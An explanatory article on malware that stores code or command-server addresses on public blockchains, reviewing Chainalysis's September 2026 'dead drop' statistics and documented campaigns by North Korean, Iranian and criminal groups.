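# Malicious code on public blockchains in the attacks reported in September 2026

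## How public blockchains came to be used by malware

*EtherHiding & Blockchain Dead Drops*, published by the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis on 17 September 2026, reported that a growing number of attackers, some of them working for North Korea or Iran, use public blockchains to store malicious code or to leave instructions for malware already running on victims' machines. Chainalysis put the rise at 440% and named the technique the blockchain dead drop. Its researchers attributed the danger to the technique's durability rather than its destructive power, because a campaign that keeps its instructions on a blockchain can survive the loss of its servers and web addresses.

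### A shared record that accepts almost any data

A public blockchain is a record that many independent computers maintain together, with no central master copy. The computers belong to companies and individuals in many countries. They run compatible software and accept a new entry only if it follows the network's rules. Anyone can read the record, and anyone can add to it for a fee. Bitcoin, the oldest public blockchain, records payments in its own currency. Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, a similar network that the crypto exchange Binance launched in 2020, also run programs.

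Old entries stay in the record because of how new ones are added. The computers add entries in batches, called blocks, and each block contains a short numerical fingerprint of the one before it. Changing an old entry would change its block's fingerprint, which would no longer match the one stored in the next block, and the mismatch would continue through every later block. The other computers hold their own copies and would reject the altered version. The design is meant to stop anyone from quietly undoing a payment made five years ago, but it protects all other data in the record equally well.

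Much of that record has nothing to do with payments. A transaction is a signed entry that someone adds to a blockchain. It usually moves coins from one account to another, but it can also carry some data that the sender chooses. The network checks the signature and the fee, but not what the data mean.

Smart contracts are more flexible. Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson (2025), in *DPRK Adopts EtherHiding*, a report from Google's threat researchers, define a smart contract as code on a blockchain that carries out actions automatically when certain conditions are met. People use them to trade or lend without a middleman. A smart contract can also store text, and its author can let its owner replace that text later. Anyone who looks up the contract then gets the newest version, while older ones remain in the chain's history.

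Attackers who store malicious material on blockchains are using the technology as its designers meant it to work. According to the Korean journalist 채 (2026), in *체이널리시스, 북한·이란 악성코드 블록체인에 숨긴 “데드드롭” 440% 급증 경고*, Chainalysis said explicitly that nobody had broken the cryptography of Bitcoin, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain, Tron or any other network, or breached a blockchain's protocol, the set of rules its computers follow. Researchers who analysed the earlier cases also found ordinary transactions and look-ups. Storing a server's address on a blockchain does not by itself make people's coins easier to steal.

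### What malware needs after it has infected a machine

The first piece of malware to reach a machine is often a small loader that has to fetch the rest. Even a complete program must be able to contact the attacker's computer, known as the command server. In *Malware Coordination using the Blockchain*, a 2018 security conference paper, Pletinckx, Trap and Doerr describe how the server sends commands to the infected machine and receives stolen data or, in the case of ransomware, the keys that lock the victim's files. They count this connection among the most vulnerable parts of the operation. A defender who learns the server's address can block it and cut off every infected machine at once, and a complaint to the network provider may be enough to get the server switched off.

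Attackers have spent two decades looking for ways round this. Defenders can easily block a numerical internet address written into the malware. A domain name works better because its owner can quickly point it at a new server, but a registrar can suspend the name and the police can seize it. From 2006 onwards, some malware generated its own domain names. Within a few years one worm, Conficker C, was generating about 50,000 a day, and its operators needed to register only one or a few of them. But an infected machine would try dozens or hundreds of non-existent names before finding one that existed, and defenders learned to search for this pattern. On one research network, such failures made up only about 0.5% of all answers to normal look-ups.

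Attackers still needed a fixed place where infected machines could always look and which only the attacker could change. *The challenge of defending against bulletproof dead drops on public blockchains* (Raghuprasad, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group Talos, presents the move to blockchains as the next step in this evolution away from central servers and domain names written into the malware.

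The name Chainalysis chose comes from espionage. In a dead drop, one person leaves a message or package at an agreed spot for another to collect later, so the two never have to meet. Google's researchers had already used the phrase in 2025, when they compared a blockchain transaction to a "dead drop resolver", security jargon for a public place where malware looks up its next destination. The comparison is imperfect because a spy's hiding place works only while it stays secret, and anyone, including investigators, can read a public blockchain.

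Attackers typically use blockchains only after the first infection, Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, told Bloomberg. That infection often comes through conventional means, such as a malicious download or a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that the victim has reason to trust. Claims Journal reprinted the Bloomberg article as *AI Fuels 440% Surge in Hackers Using Blockchains to Aid Attacks* (2026). Someone who has never owned cryptocurrency can therefore be a victim, and using a blockchain does not in itself expose a machine to this kind of malware.

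### Stored code and stored directions

Attackers sometimes store malicious code on a blockchain and sometimes store only the current location of a command server. The two are easily confused, and press coverage of the September report tended to speak of hidden code. The Claims Journal article, for example, opens with hidden code but later describes instructions that tell malware where to send information. Chainalysis uses "blockchain dead drop" for both.

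When a blockchain holds only the address of a command server, the authorities can still seize that server, which is usually an ordinary machine in a data centre. The attacker then has to rent another and post its address. When the blockchain holds the malicious code itself, an infected machine can collect it without contacting any server of the attacker's, though the attacker normally needs a server later, if only to receive what the malware steals. In the North Korean campaign that Kojusner and colleagues examined, infected machines took a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder remote control, straight from a blockchain, and the backdoor then connected to a conventional command server.

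Attackers have stored code in both transactions and smart contracts, so the location of material on a blockchain does not show whether it is code or directions. In the early cases, directions were mostly in transactions and code mostly in smart contracts, but the later cases do not follow this pattern. The group behind the North Korean campaign, which Google labels UNC5342, kept a downloader in a smart contract on BNB Smart Chain and the backdoor in Ethereum transactions.

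### The cases before 2025

Chainalysis told Bloomberg that the practice was not new, and a short history of it circulated in the press that September. 채 took a version from the trade site BlockchainReporter, which had relied on BleepingComputer and other security reporting. That version lists the Necurs botnet (a network of infected machines under one operator's control) in 2013, the Glupteba botnet in 2019 and the ClearFake campaign in mid-2023. Security researchers' accounts from the time support the outline, but they give a different date for one case and add another between the first two.

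The 2013 case depended on Namecoin, an offshoot of Bitcoin that appeared in 2011 and keeps domain names on its own blockchain. Users can register a name ending in .bit and record on the blockchain which server it leads to. ICANN, which oversees ordinary endings such as .com, has no authority over .bit. No government or organisation can suspend a .bit name, as the botnet-tracking project abuse.ch explained in *.bit* (2017).

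David Sancho and Robert McArdle of the security firm Trend Micro published a study of .bit names in September 2013. According to CoinDesk's *Trend Micro Report Finds Criminals Unlikely to Abuse Namecoin*, they had analysed malware of the Necurs family, which usually arrived attached to spam email, and found that it repeatedly connected to four .bit names. MalwareTech's *Necurs.P2P* (2016) cites a description of a Necurs variant with .bit names that the security firm Blue Coat published in the same month. MalwareTech believed, but was not certain, that this variant belonged to the original Necurs line.

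The Necurs operators stored server addresses on the blockchain, not code. At least in later years, the botnet did not rely solely on those addresses. Bitsight's *Joint Effort with Microsoft to Disrupt Massive Criminal Botnet Necurs* says the malware first tried a list of addresses built into it and used .bit names only when those failed.

Sancho and McArdle did not expect the idea to catch on. An ordinary computer cannot look up a .bit name unless someone changes its network settings, and they thought an alert administrator would notice. Trend Micro repeats this judgement in its summary of the study, TrendAI's *Bit Domain Used To Deliver Malware and other Threats*. The forecast did not hold. In September 2017 abuse.ch reported that a .bit name had served a banking trojan for almost nine months and still worked. The report's author could not name another command-server domain from recent years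 that had lasted as long. The following spring Eitzman, Goody and Valdez (2018), in *How the Rise of Cryptocurrencies Is Shaping the Cyber Crime Landscape*, listed eleven malware families, including Necurs, that they had seen using Namecoin names. They also found that discussion of Namecoin and .bit on criminal forums had increased sharply from 2015.

By then criminals had moved on to Bitcoin itself, earlier than press accounts suggest. Cerber was a family of ransomware whose makers let other criminals spread it for a share of the profits. Pletinckx and two colleagues followed it from July 2016 to October 2017 and found that its copies used the public transactions of a fixed Bitcoin account to find the current domain. The operators could redirect every infected machine with a single transaction, and they posted seven new domains in the first two weeks of June 2017. Each machine went directly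 to the right domain, so it no longer produced the run of failed look-ups that could reveal an infection. The researchers called the method highly robust and predicted that malware authors would soon adopt it widely.

Glupteba is the better-known Bitcoin case. Trend Micro's *Glupteba Hits Routers and Updates C&C Servers*, from September 2019, described malware that spread through malicious adverts on file-sharing sites, stole passwords and browsing data, and turned routers into relays for spam. Its operators stored the encrypted address of their current command server in Bitcoin transactions. If they lost the server, they could add another transaction and the infected machines would find the replacement. Trend Micro still considered the technique uncommon, but in the same month researchers at Check Point found a new version of Redaman, banking malware aimed mostly at Russian speakers, with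 server addresses hidden in Bitcoin transactions. Eisenkraft and Olshtein (2019), in *Pony’s C&C servers hidden inside the Bitcoin blockchain*, wrote that they had already seen other methods of doing this. In each of these Bitcoin cases, the blockchain held only server addresses, not the malware itself.

The ClearFake campaign put malicious code on a public blockchain. Its operators broke into websites built with WordPress, a widely used publishing program, and covered the pages with a convincing notice that the visitor's browser needed an update. Visitors who accepted the fake update installed malware that stole passwords and other data. The operators first kept part of the code that displayed the notice in accounts at Cloudflare, a large internet services company. After Cloudflare blocked the accounts, they moved that code to a smart contract on BNB Smart Chain.

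The main source for the move to blockchains is Guardio's *“EtherHiding” Hiding Web2 Malicious Code in Web3 Smart Contracts*, which the Israeli security firm published in October 2023. Krebs on Security (2023) reported the same sequence of events that month but relied on Guardio, so it adds little independent confirmation. Guardio traced the contract's creation to 9 September 2023, and Google's team also dates the start of the method to that month. The press history's date of "mid-2023" is somewhat too early.

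Guardio could read everything the operators had written to the contract. The first entry was a trial consisting of the word "test". The later ones were a few lines of working code whose main purpose was to fetch another program from a web domain that the operators controlled. They changed that domain almost daily by updating the contract, which cost between 2 and 60 US cents each time. Guardio counted at least 30 domains, and over a two-week period it detected more than 500 hacked websites involved. This case made "code on the blockchain" a familiar idea, but it is hard to classify strictly as either code or directions to code, because the part of the stored text that kept changing was largely a direction to somewhere else.

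Guardio called the method EtherHiding. In the narrow sense, the word means hiding malicious code in a smart contract. Kojusner and colleagues explain it that way in the body of their report, but in their introduction they use it for any storing and fetching of malicious payloads through blockchain transactions. This broader use has since become common, and it overlaps almost entirely with what Chainalysis means by a blockchain dead drop. Google calls the ClearFake operators UNC5142 and classes them as financially motivated criminals. Google's researchers have seen another group, UNC5342, using the method since February 2025, the first time they had observed a state-backed group doing so.

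## What Chainalysis counted

Google's researchers had followed individual groups as they adopted the method, while Chainalysis tried to measure its use by all attackers. Its main result is that attackers made an average of about two malicious writes a day to public blockchains before the middle of 2025, and about 11 a day afterward. A malicious write is one recorded act of placing code or directions for malware on a blockchain. Creating a smart contract that holds a server's address is one write, and replacing that address later is a second.

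Chainalysis has identified more than 15 campaigns and reportedly follows the activity on five major blockchains and in more than ten named malware families. These totals overlap because one campaign can use several chains or several pieces of malware. The North Korean group UNC5342 spread a single operation over three chains. If exactly 15 campaigns were active and all were equally busy, 11 writes a day would come to about five a week from each. Their activity is probably uneven, and with so few campaigns, one or two heavy users can shift the average considerably.

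### Two growth rates

The more exact rates are 2.06 and 11.1 writes a day, so the later rate is about 5.39 times the earlier one. Subtracting the original amount leaves a rise of 439%, which Chainalysis gives as 440%. Claims Journal rounds the rates to two and 11, which gives a rise of 450%.

The headline of Chainalysis's own report uses a different figure, a "5.2x" surge year on year, which is a rise of 420%. The 440% figure instead compares the number of writes with the period before mid-2025, when Chinese developers released powerful open-weight AI models (models anyone can download and run, which most press reports call open-source). The comparison doesn't show whether those models caused the rise.

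The two figures, a 420% rise in a year and a 440% rise since the launch of certain AI models, are nearly the same size. If both comparisons end at 11.1 writes a day, the rate a year earlier was 11.1 divided by 5.2, or about 2.1, which is almost the same as the average before the models appeared. But measuring the rise from the models' launch invites readers to assume that the models caused it. Udinmwen (2026) covered the report for TechRadar in *AI is helping hackers hide malware instructions on blockchains*, and one version of the article's headline made that causal claim directly, stating that unrestricted AI models "have pushed these attacks up 440%".

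Other accounts were unclear about the dates. Claims Journal said the 440% rise took "less than a year" but measured it from the middle of 2025, more than a year before its article appeared. 채's article says the rise happened "in one year" in a subheading, since the middle of last year in the opening paragraph, and in less than a year further down. The headline of Uko (2026), *Blockchain-assisted cyberattacks surge fivefold, driven by Iranian and North Korean state actors*, fits either percentage, and the summary gives 440% with no starting date. BlockchainReporter, as 채 quotes it, kept the two percentages separate, but it dated the 440% rise from when people began using the Chinese models to produce malware. That is harder to date than the models' launch, which Chainalysis used as its starting point.

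The phrase "less than a year" may reflect when Chainalysis's data end, though this is a guess. The latest period Chainalysis mentions is the second quarter of 2026. If its data stop at the end of June, a count that begins with a launch in the middle of 2025 would cover slightly under 12 months, and most of the press versions would be roughly right.

Bloomberg's wording, as Claims Journal reprinted it, leaves unclear whether 11 writes a day is the most recent rate or the average since the models came out. If it is the average, attackers might have jumped to 11 a day in the summer of 2025 and stayed there, or they might equally have climbed steadily from two a day to 20. In the second case, the rate was still rising at the end of the period and had reached nearly double the published figure. For anyone planning defences, which of these happened matters far more than the difference between 420%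 and 440%.

### How much of it comes from states

Chainalysis's summary attributes "the majority" of blockchain dead drop activity to state actors, and Claims Journal repeats this without a number. Chainalysis gives two figures. As of the second quarter of 2026, groups linked to North Korea and Iran accounted for about two-thirds of the activity newly observed each quarter. State-linked groups accounted for about half of all the activity Chainalysis tracks.

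Both can be true because one describes new activity and the other describes the whole record so far. Suppose a firm has recorded 1,000 writes by the end of March, 400 of them by state groups. Between April and June it records 600 more, 400 of them by state groups. State groups then account for two-thirds of the new writes but half of the whole record, or 800 out of 1,600. The overall share is lower because it includes the older writes, most of them by criminals. It will keep rising as long as state groups make up a larger share of new writes than of those already recorded.

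"Majority" therefore fits the quarterly share of two-thirds, but it fits the overall share only if "about half" means slightly more than half. Both figures come from 채 alone. In the same sentence, 채 applies the two-thirds to one particular quarter and to "each quarter", so it is unclear how long the share has been that high. It cannot have been very long, because 채 says the states' part was negligible at the beginning of 2024. That is consistent with the first sighting by Kojusner and colleagues in February 2025.

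The share and the daily rate together give a rough idea of where the growth came from. If state groups made two-thirds of the 11.1 writes a day, they made about 7.4 and everyone else made about 3.7. Before mid-2025, all attackers together made 2.06 a day. State groups would then account for between three-fifths and four-fifths of the increase, depending on how many of the early writes were theirs. Criminals would still have increased their writes by at least 80%. The calculation assumes that "activity" in the two-thirds figure means writes and that the figure covers the same period as the 11.1, and neither is certain. If it is even roughly right, a handful of government-backed teams produced most of the rise, and the total depends heavily on how they choose to work.

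### Writes, attacks and victims

Chainalysis counted writes, and a write may belong to an attack that infects thousands of machines or to one that infects none. The count therefore does not support the report's headline, which describes a surge in "Blockchain-Assisted Cyberattacks", or the similar wording in much of the press. The summary of Uko's article, for example, says that dead-drop attacks have risen 440%. According to Bloomberg, Chainalysis has not tracked how many attacks succeeded or how much money victims lost.

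Part of the reason is that looking up the contents of a smart contract is free and leaves no trace on the blockchain, according to Netskope, a security company that has published a guide to these techniques for defenders. Because the chain records writes, an analyst can count how often an attacker changed the directions, but cannot tell from the chain alone how many machines collected them.

The number of writes can rise without any new attackers or victims. In an invented example, operator A posts the address of a command server once a month, and 5,000 infected machines use it. Operator B controls only 50 machines but moves to a new server every day, posting a new address each time. In a 30-day month, A makes one write and B makes 30, for a total of 31. Over the next 30 days, B moves twice a day and makes 60 writes, so the total almost doubles to 61. A accounts for only one of those writes,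 though it controls a hundred times as many machines as B.

B might have moved more often because its command servers were being switched off sooner. If hosting companies and police get quicker at switching off these servers, attackers have to post new addresses more often, so successful work by defenders can raise the count.

Operators in the documented cases updated their contracts at different rates. Breached.Company's *The Immutable Threat* repeats Google's finding that UNC5342 updated one contract more than 20 times in four months, or roughly once every six days, at about $1.37 per update. The ClearFake operators made changes almost daily in 2023, so they would have added about six times as many writes to a count over the same length of time. Neither rate measures how many people were harmed.

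But a very large attack may need very few writes to a blockchain. In August 2026 attackers tampered with more than 440 packages on npm, a public library of ready-made JavaScript code. (The number matches Chainalysis's percentage by coincidence.) The malware, which Netskope calls ChainDrop, checked a single Ethereum contract to find out where to send stolen data, so one entry there could have served every infected machine.

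Google counted compromised web pages in its work on UNC5142, the ClearFake group. It found about 14,000 pages carrying code linked to the group between late 2024 and the middle of 2025, according to SiteGuarding's *Cybercriminals Weaponize Blockchain Technology to Hide Malware Distribution Networks*. Those months fall in the period when Chainalysis counted about two writes a day by all attackers together. *New Group on the Block* (Magee, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports no activity by the group after late July 2025. The number of writes multiplied at about the time when this operation, one of the most widespread known of its kind, appeared to go quiet. The number of hacked pages might therefore have fallen while the number of writes rose, though a count of hacked pages is not a count of victims either, since many visitors will ignore what the pages show them.

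Much of the malicious code that attackers produce may never reach a victim. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples with links to AI and found that only 12 of them, or 3%, had reached machines in real use. That rate doesn't necessarily apply to blockchain writes, because someone who pays to update a server's address probably has infected machines waiting for it, whereas a malware sample may be an experiment that its author never released. But writes can also be experiments, like the ClearFake operators' trial entry, and Bloomberg did not report whether the Chainalysis figures would include such an entry.

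### Detection and the low starting level

Chainalysis can count only the writes that it or somebody else has recognised as malicious. A server's address in a smart contract looks much like any other stored data until an investigator finds the malware that reads it. The investigator can then add both the contract's old writes and its new ones to the count.

The delay can be long. In July 2026 Trend Micro described an attack it had analysed in May. The attack used four smart contracts, all created from one account, and the oldest had been in place for almost a year. The contracts held ClearFake code, ten months after Google last saw the group it associates with that campaign. Either the group had continued without Google seeing it, or someone else had taken over its tools. An analyst who didn't know about those four contracts would have missed every write to them since the middle of 2025.

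Detection can distort the percentage in either direction. Google's two reports of October 2025 drew attention to the method. If more researchers then looked for it, they would have been more likely to find active campaigns than ones that had already ended, which would exaggerate the growth. But the newest campaigns have had the least time to be noticed, so the latest figures may be too low. Nobody outside Chainalysis can easily tell which effect is stronger.

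Chainalysis has made large corrections of this kind to its other statistics. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) explains that the firm's yearly totals for illicit cryptocurrency rise after publication, as it identifies more criminal accounts and adds their past transactions. Its first estimate for 2023 was $24.2 billion, and a year later it raised that to $46.1 billion, an increase of 90%. Those totals measure money, and much of the increase came from adding certain kinds of organisation, such as sellers operating through the Huione marketplace. But the daily rates of malicious writes depend on the same kind of identification, so they will probably change as well.

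Because the starting level is so low, small corrections to it have a large effect on the percentage rise. If investigators later found one extra write a day from before mid-2025 and none from the period after, the rise would be from 3.06 to 11.1 writes a day, or about 263%, which is some 175 points lower than without the correction. If they instead found one extra write a day in the later period only, the rise would be about 487%, an increase of fewer than 50 points. The earlier figure is therefore the one that most needs checking. It would also help to know how far back the earlier period goes, because an average that includes many months when hardly anyone used the method will be lower than one that covers only the spring of 2025.

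The increase from 2.06 to 11.1 writes a day is about nine writes a day. The percentage is large because the starting level was low, and the same increase from 20 a day would have been a rise of 45%. Over a full year, the two rates come to about 750 and 4,050 writes, and missed entries could close that gap only if they were very numerous and nearly all old. A percentage increase in the hundreds is what one would expect when a few well-organised groups take up a technique that had few regular users before.

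### Who did the counting

Chainalysis sells the kind of monitoring that its report recommends. Its products trace money across blockchains, watch transactions in real time and supply threat intelligence, and its customers include police forces, crypto exchanges and national security agencies. Chainalysis argues that traditional threat-intelligence platforms can miss what happens on a blockchain, leaving a gap "that blockchain intelligence can help close". A bigger threat makes that argument more persuasive, so the firm has a reason to prefer the word "cyberattacks" to "writes" and to put the most striking percentage in its summary. This doesn't mean the numbers are wrong, and Chainalysis is better placed than most to produce them because its work involves identifying the owners of blockchain accounts.

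No other organisation appears to have published a comparable count, which would settle more than arguments about motive. Google's two reports each cover a single group, and Trend Micro's analysis covers one campaign. Netskope describes eight unrelated malware families on three chains: Solana, TON and Ethereum, with networks that run the same kind of programs as Ethereum counted as part of it. Two months after the Chainalysis report, Raghuprasad described attackers using Bitcoin, Tron, Solana and Ethereum-type smart contracts. These accounts confirm that the practice is real and has spread across networks and types of attacker, but they do not provide a second measurement of its growth. Most of their publishers also sell security products.

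Chainalysis's count should be easier to check than most measurements of computer crime, because the writes are public and will remain so. Rival firms cannot do the same with victim counts taken from a company's private incident reports. Any competent analyst could repeat the count with Chainalysis's list of the accounts and contracts it classed as malicious and its rule for what makes a separate write. The analyst could also see how many of the 11 writes a day came from the busiest two or three operators.

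## The groups and campaigns described in the reports

Chainalysis identified more than 15 campaigns and describes three of them: a North Korean operation, a suspected Iranian one and a Russian-speaking criminal service. Google's two reports of October 2025 describe the North Korean group, UNC5342, in more detail and also cover the criminals Google calls UNC5142.

To attribute an attack, analysts have to show that the same operator carried out several intrusions, then find out who that operator is or works for. They often manage only the first step. The "UNC" in Google's labels stands for "uncategorised", and Google's analysts use it for a cluster of activity that they have not yet merged with an established group. They are confident that UNC5342 works for North Korea. They describe UNC5142 as financially motivated but do not name a country behind it.

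### North Korea's fake job interviews

Kojusner and colleagues found that UNC5342 began using blockchains in an existing campaign, which the security firm Palo Alto Networks had named Contagious Interview. The group approaches software and web developers, especially in cryptocurrency and technology. Google's researchers believe it wants to steal cryptocurrency for a government under international sanctions, gather intelligence, and gain a foothold inside technology companies.

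The operators pose as recruiters on LinkedIn and job boards, often from well-known firms. They have sometimes invented the employer too, as with BlockNovas LLC and Angeloper Agency, and given it a website and social media accounts. The conversation often moves to Telegram or Discord before the candidate is given a technical test, which involves downloading a project that contains malware from a code-sharing site such as GitHub. In another version, the candidate joins a video interview, sees a false error message and installs a supposed fix. Neither request would seem very strange to a programmer looking for work, since applicants expect to run unfamiliar code in a test and video calls often go wrong.

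The attack used the blockchains after the candidate had run the first file. They stored further malware, including the backdoor, which the operators could replace cheaply.

The malware searched browsers such as Chrome and Edge for saved passwords, payment cards and session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to a website. It also searched for the contents of cryptocurrency wallets and password managers. The operators reserved the backdoor for high-value targets. It let them copy files and move further into a company's network. Kojusner and colleagues connect the campaign to "numerous cryptocurrency heists" but give no total for the losses.

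Some victims may never have spoken to a recruiter. Google's researchers report a link between UNC5342's contract on BNB Smart Chain and a June 2025 attack on React Native Aria and GlueStack, two sets of ready-made code for building apps. In that attack, someone added malware to npm packages that developers already trusted. The shared contract is better evidence of a connection than a similar technique would be, because although anyone can read a contract, an attacker who relies on one that somebody else controls gives that person power over the attack.

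Google's researchers published much less about why they hold North Korea responsible than about how the campaign works. They point out that its two aims suit the North Korean government, but that is weak evidence by itself, because plenty of criminals want cryptocurrency and some also sell access to company networks. Security firms often withhold their best evidence so that attackers don't learn which mistakes gave them away. Google's judgement is more credible because it has followed North Korean hackers for years, but outsiders have to take part of it on trust.

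In September 2026 Chainalysis attributed activity on a different set of blockchains to the same group, UNC5342. It reported that the group kept instructions for its malware on BNB Smart Chain and used entries on two other public blockchains, Tron and Aptos, to direct infected machines to those instructions. Aptos was the backup if the look-up on Tron failed. The malware stole browser data, passwords and cryptocurrency wallet details, much as in Google's account.

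The two reports only partly agree on which chains the group used. Google's researchers had found it on BNB Smart Chain and Ethereum. They thought it unusual for an attacker to use more than one chain, and suggested that separate North Korean teams might be running different parts of the operation. They also noted that the group could save on fees by moving material from Ethereum to BNB Smart Chain. Chainalysis's description suggests that the group also wanted a backup in case one route stopped working. The group may have changed its set-up between the two reports, or run both set-ups at once.

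Chainalysis also adopted Google's label, and perhaps its conclusion about who the group works for. If Chainalysis's analysts matched the Tron and Aptos activity to UNC5342 through shared code or accounts, but relied on Google for the link to North Korea, the two firms' statements amount to a single attribution to North Korea.

In September 2025, the cryptocurrency-tracing company Crystal Intelligence brought in the information-sharing group Ransom-ISAC to investigate a similar campaign, in which attackers tried to steal cryptocurrency and data. The attackers reached their target through a private GitHub project containing malware, and they stored malicious code and instructions in blockchain transactions. Smart and Sovershennyi, who wrote the study's financial section, traced stolen funds across BNB Smart Chain and Tron and linked the wallets to other thefts from exchanges that they attribute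 to North Korea.

The strength of such a connection depends on whether the earlier attributions are right and how directly the money moved, because otherwise unrelated thieves may use the same launderers. Crystal Intelligence's *How we proved North Korea’s blockchain malware campaign* (2025), which is credited to the company's marketing team, makes a stronger claim than this kind of evidence usually supports. Still, other analysts can examine payments on a public record, unlike evidence that a security firm keeps private. The campaign looks much like UNC5342's, with its poisoned coding project and use of several chains, but this does not establish that the same people ran both.

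### Iran and the Satoshi Nakamoto address

Chainalysis reports that suspected operators linked to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence, the country's main civilian intelligence service, placed directions to a command server in Bitcoin transactions. They sent the transactions to a well-known address long associated with Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin.

The address has no link to the attackers. Anyone can send coins to any Bitcoin address without asking its owner, so the transactions don't suggest that Nakamoto took part or that somebody broke into Nakamoto's wallet. According to 채, Chainalysis says the address served only as a permanent, public place for infected machines to look.

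Kojusner and colleagues found that UNC5342 had similarly sent its Ethereum transactions to a well-known address that people use for destroying coins, and that the choice of recipient made no difference to the malware. The two operations could easily have adopted this practice independently, so it is weak evidence of cooperation between Iran and North Korea.

The transactions can't show that an Iranian ministry was involved either. A Bitcoin payment records accounts and amounts, but not the sender's name, nationality or employer. To attribute the attack, analysts would need other evidence, such as the malware that read the directions, the servers it contacted or the people it spied on. The report gives none of this, and does not say how the operators first reached their victims or what they took. The word "suspected" matters here because outsiders have even less evidence than in the North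 Korean case.

Researchers have documented an Iranian group that also uses Bitcoin data and may or may not be the one Chainalysis meant. Security firms call it Infy or Prince of Persia, and it has been active for almost two decades. According to the threat-intelligence firm KELA, the group's malware now derives some of its command servers' names from the Bitcoin blockchain. Tomer Bar, who studied the group at the security firm SafeBreach, described the same feature to The Hacker News (2026). The newest version, Tornado, can generate domain names by itself or recover fixed ones from blockchain data.

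SafeBreach told The Hacker News (2025) that the Infy group specialises in spying on dissidents, academics and other high-value targets over long periods, and that a recent campaign had reached victims in Iran, Iraq, Turkey, India, Canada and Europe. The operators hid their malware inside Excel documents. KELA says they have also exploited a flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program.

Palmer (2026), in *Iranian Hacking Group Found Hosting C2 Infrastructure in the US*, reports that Infy can steal data from a victim's device, including documents, screenshots and sound recordings. The group has also collected Telegram chats. Telegram encrypts messages in transit, but malware can read them on a victim's computer.

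Much of the evidence about who runs Infy concerns timing. KELA found that the group's command servers disappeared and returned in step with Iran's internet blackout in January 2026. Bar, by then at another security firm, Semperis, told Palmer that the group seemed to go quiet in February, around the time of US and Israeli strikes on Iran, and that earlier conflicts had also interrupted its work. The group probably has people in Iran, since its servers followed the blackout. Its long interest in opponents of the government suggests a state sponsor, but neither observation is evidence for the Ministry of Intelligence over any other Iranian agency.

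Blockchains seem to be a small part of what Infy does. Palmer's article on the findings Semperis published in October 2026 does not mention them. It describes an ordinary server that the group had rented from an American hosting company. This was the first time in at least 12 years that researchers had caught an Iranian group using US servers. Semperis advised potential victims to watch for unusual Telegram traffic, because the malware can receive commands through that service.

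Chainalysis and the researchers who study Infy both describe Iranian operators who use Bitcoin to direct malware to a server, but the published accounts do not identify the two cases as one. Infy's targets and methods therefore can't be used to fill gaps in Chainalysis's report, and evidence about who runs Infy does not automatically strengthen the attribution to the ministry.

### A rental service on Polygon

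Chainalysis's main criminal example is a Russian-speaking organisation that rents out malware. The organisation uses smart contracts on Polygon, a blockchain that runs the same kind of programs as Ethereum, to tell infected machines where to find their command server. According to Chainalysis, one wallet manages several of these contracts at once, and the organisation assigns separate contracts to different criminal customers or campaigns.

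Chainalysis thinks this arrangement now lets small and unskilled attackers rent infrastructure comparable to what state-linked groups use. This is plausible for the part that runs on a blockchain, since updating a contract costs very little and the customer doesn't need to understand how it works. But renting the service would not give these attackers a team that can stage convincing job interviews for months.

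The report does not say who the victims are or how the customers reach them. Because the service is rented out, both probably vary by customer. Some accounts connected with the service also had links to the sale of fraudulent tokens and to clipboard hijacking, in which malware waits for a victim to copy a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with the thief's. Both are ways of stealing cryptocurrency, so at least some people around the service had an interest in crypto users. The operators may have run those schemes themselves, or their customers may have.

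The label "Russian-speaking" is weak evidence of where the operators live, because millions of people outside Russia speak Russian, and even weaker evidence of ties to a government. The headline of Uko's article lists "Russia-linked groups" directly after Iranian and North Korean state actors, so a reader could easily take them for Russian government hackers. 채 describes them as a criminal organisation with paying customers.

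A shared wallet helps show that several contracts belong to one business, but it does not identify the customers. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026), a survey of mostly state-linked hacking, observes more generally that it is harder to tell who is behind an intrusion because many groups now rent malware or share tools. It also lists public blockchains among the legitimate services that attackers use to control malware, alongside large cloud platforms and text-sharing sites.

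REVSTEALER, a password-stealing program examined in Elastic Security Labs' *Credential harvesting that survives takedowns*, also uses Polygon. It keeps its backup server addresses in smart contracts there, so the blockchain is a reserve, as it was for the Necurs botnet. REVSTEALER and the rental service have only the chain and a general method in common, and anyone can use either, so the similarity is not enough to count REVSTEALER among the service's products.

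*Malicious browser extension*, also from Elastic Security Labs, describes KREMLIN, an add-on for Chrome and related browsers that victims did not choose to install. It steals banking sessions, which can let a thief into an account that the owner has already logged in to, and it finds its command server through Ethereum smart contracts. The name alone is not enough evidence to group it with the Russian cases.

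### UNC5142 and the hacked WordPress sites

UNC5342 targets individual developers, while UNC5142 apparently attacks any vulnerable website it can find. Magee and colleagues, who tracked UNC5142 from late 2023, saw it break into WordPress sites in many industries and regions. Each site gave the group access to visitors who trusted the page. The attacks harmed both the site owners and the visitors whose computers the malware infected.

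Visitors first saw a false notice, which until mid-2024 was usually the ClearFake campaign's fake browser update. The operators then switched to fake security checks and error messages that tried to persuade people to run a harmful command on their computers. In January 2025 they imitated a test for telling people from bots and a privacy agreement. The next month they copied a Cloudflare warning about unusual traffic, and by May they had a version for both Windows and Mac users.

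Smart contracts on BNB Smart Chain stored material for these notices, including the current location of the fake page. The operators could change that location for every hacked site at once, without breaking into the sites again.

Magee and colleagues put the cost of a typical change at between 25 cents and $1.50, and found that the money first placed in an operator's wallet was enough for several hundred changes. At $1.50 each, 300 changes would cost $450, which would have been a trivial expense for a group whose code appeared on about 14,000 web pages.

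Most of the malware delivered to visitors stole passwords and other saved data. Google's researchers saw several well-known products, including Vidar, Lumma and, for Macs, Atomic. They did not attribute any of these to UNC5142, because the group may have been spreading them for other criminals. In that case, its customers would have received the stolen passwords. The public evidence does not show how UNC5142 earned its money, but Google describes the group as financially motivated.

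There is fairly good evidence that one operator was behind this activity. Over more than a year, the researchers watched the same family of code develop from a single smart contract into a system of three. The group's own wallets created the contracts and paid for the changes. At times the group ran two sets of contracts in parallel. None of this evidence shows who the group is or what country it is from, and it is unclear whether the group is still active.

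### Purpose, chain and attribution compared

The table lists the four main cases. Infy is not in the Iranian row because nobody has shown that it is the same operation as the one described there.

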